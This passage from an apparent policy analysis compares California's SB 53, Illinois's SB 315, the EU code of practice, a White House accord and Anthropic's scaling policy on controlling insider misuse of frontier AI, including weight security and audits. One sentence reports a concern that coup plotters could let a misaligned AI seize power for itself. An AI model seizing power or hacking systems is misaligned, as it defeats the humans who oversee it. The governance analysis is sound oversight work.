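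Wider access creates risks too. The IAEA counts visiting inspectors as insiders, and each copy of the weights held by an outside party is another that someone could steal. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to share systems therefore conflicts with the advice to keep weights in a few central places, unless outsiders use the models through a controlled service. Government oversight carries a similar risk because government leaders are among the possible plotters.

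These objections don't show that the audits are useless, but the problem of dependence is serious and may be the hardest to fix. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader raised the further concern that plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it, so they might make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with very advanced models. The recommendation applies once models could replace all of a developer's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or once automation plausibly contributes to doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

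### What laws, codes and companies require

California and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, the European Union has a code of practice, six companies have signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic has published plans. These documents differ in whether they cover insiders, model weights or a company's own use of compute.

| Document | Insiders | Weights | Internal compute | What outsiders may see |
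|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Yes | Unreleased weights | Risks from internal use of models, but not chip time | A published framework with redactions; the state receives confidential summaries |
| Illinois's SB 315 (law) | Indirectly, through unauthorised transfers | Unreleased weights | Risks from internal use of models | An annual auditor checks compliance from 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Yes | Unreleased weights | No accounts of chip time among its main security measures | External evaluators test models |
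| White House accord (voluntary) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | An external auditor assesses controls on models |
| Anthropic's policy and roadmap (voluntary) | Yes, both human and AI | Yes | Planned records of all critical AI development | Reviewers may see nearly complete Risk Reports |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". The law doesn't prescribe any particular control, so a developer could comply with a weak framework if it covered the required subjects and the developer followed it.

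Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk by large-scale harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, so an employee's private training run would rarely qualify.

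The law requires developers to report a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee copies an unreleased model and the company recovers the drive before anyone is harmed, the company doesn't have to report it. When a theft does qualify, the developer has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

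California doesn't require an independent audit, so it relies more on employees to report problems. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, and the law protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger. A late change removed contractors from that protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Contractors may also see misuse by a manager, but without that protection they have less reason to report it. Another late change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

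Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law, on 7 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers' frameworks must cover how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. That wording includes transfers by employees. The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing their results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

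Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the annual audit as a test of compliance with the law's framework requirements. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company reviews its access logs as promised without checking those logs for theft. How much the audit reveals about insiders will depend heavily on how specific the framework is. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with the law's minimum revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

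Developers can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show they comply with the AI Act. The code's security measures include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insider threats, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The measures vary with the security goal each developer sets.

The code also calls for independent external evaluators, but they evaluate the model, and someone testing whether a model helps to make weapons has no particular reason to examine who copied it. A developer can also do without these evaluators if it shows that its model is as safe as one already shown to comply, or if it can't find anyone suitably qualified, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

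The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The controls concern how models behave. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". None of the layers mentions employees, model weights or records of compute use.

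The board committee could still help detect misuse by senior insiders, because it receives reports from both the internal teams and the external auditor. If those reports reach the committee without going through the chief executive, staff have a way to report such misuse. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose an auditor who never examines the staff.

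The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation.

Anthropic's roadmap plan for central records searched by AI, due by 1 January 2027, comes closest of the five to the audits described here. But Anthropic presents the system as internal and doesn't promise outsiders access to the records. How well it works against senior insiders will also depend on who can change the search instructions or dismiss an alarm.

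Outsiders have a clearer role in Anthropic's Risk Reports. When a report covers models above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a version with almost nothing removed. It asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the choice. The policy entitles reviewers to the Risk Report but not to the logs behind it.

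About once a year, a separate outside review examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it doesn't assess the results. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision on a Risk Report, and the board and the trust receive it afterwards with the internal feedback. The board and the trust must also approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's systems add little to the risks other AI systems already pose. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, which makes it harder for leaders to misstate the company's controls but also means that more potential insiders know what those controls are.

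Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than external evaluators usually have. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access, including who pays the evaluators, what they may see and how to protect their independence.
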